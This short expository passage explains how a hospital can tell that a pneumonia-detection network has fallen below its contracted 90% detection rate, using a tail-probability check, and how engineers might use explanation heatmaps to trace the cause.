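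Suppose the contract requires the network to detect 90% of pneumonia cases, but after deployment it detects only 80 of the next 100 confirmed cases. If its average detection rate were still 90%, it would detect 80 or fewer about 0.2% of the time. The hospital should then stop relying on the network, even if every heatmap looks sensible. Engineers can compare explanations from before and after the decline to identify a possible cause, such as a new label or machine, and test it by changing the X-rays.
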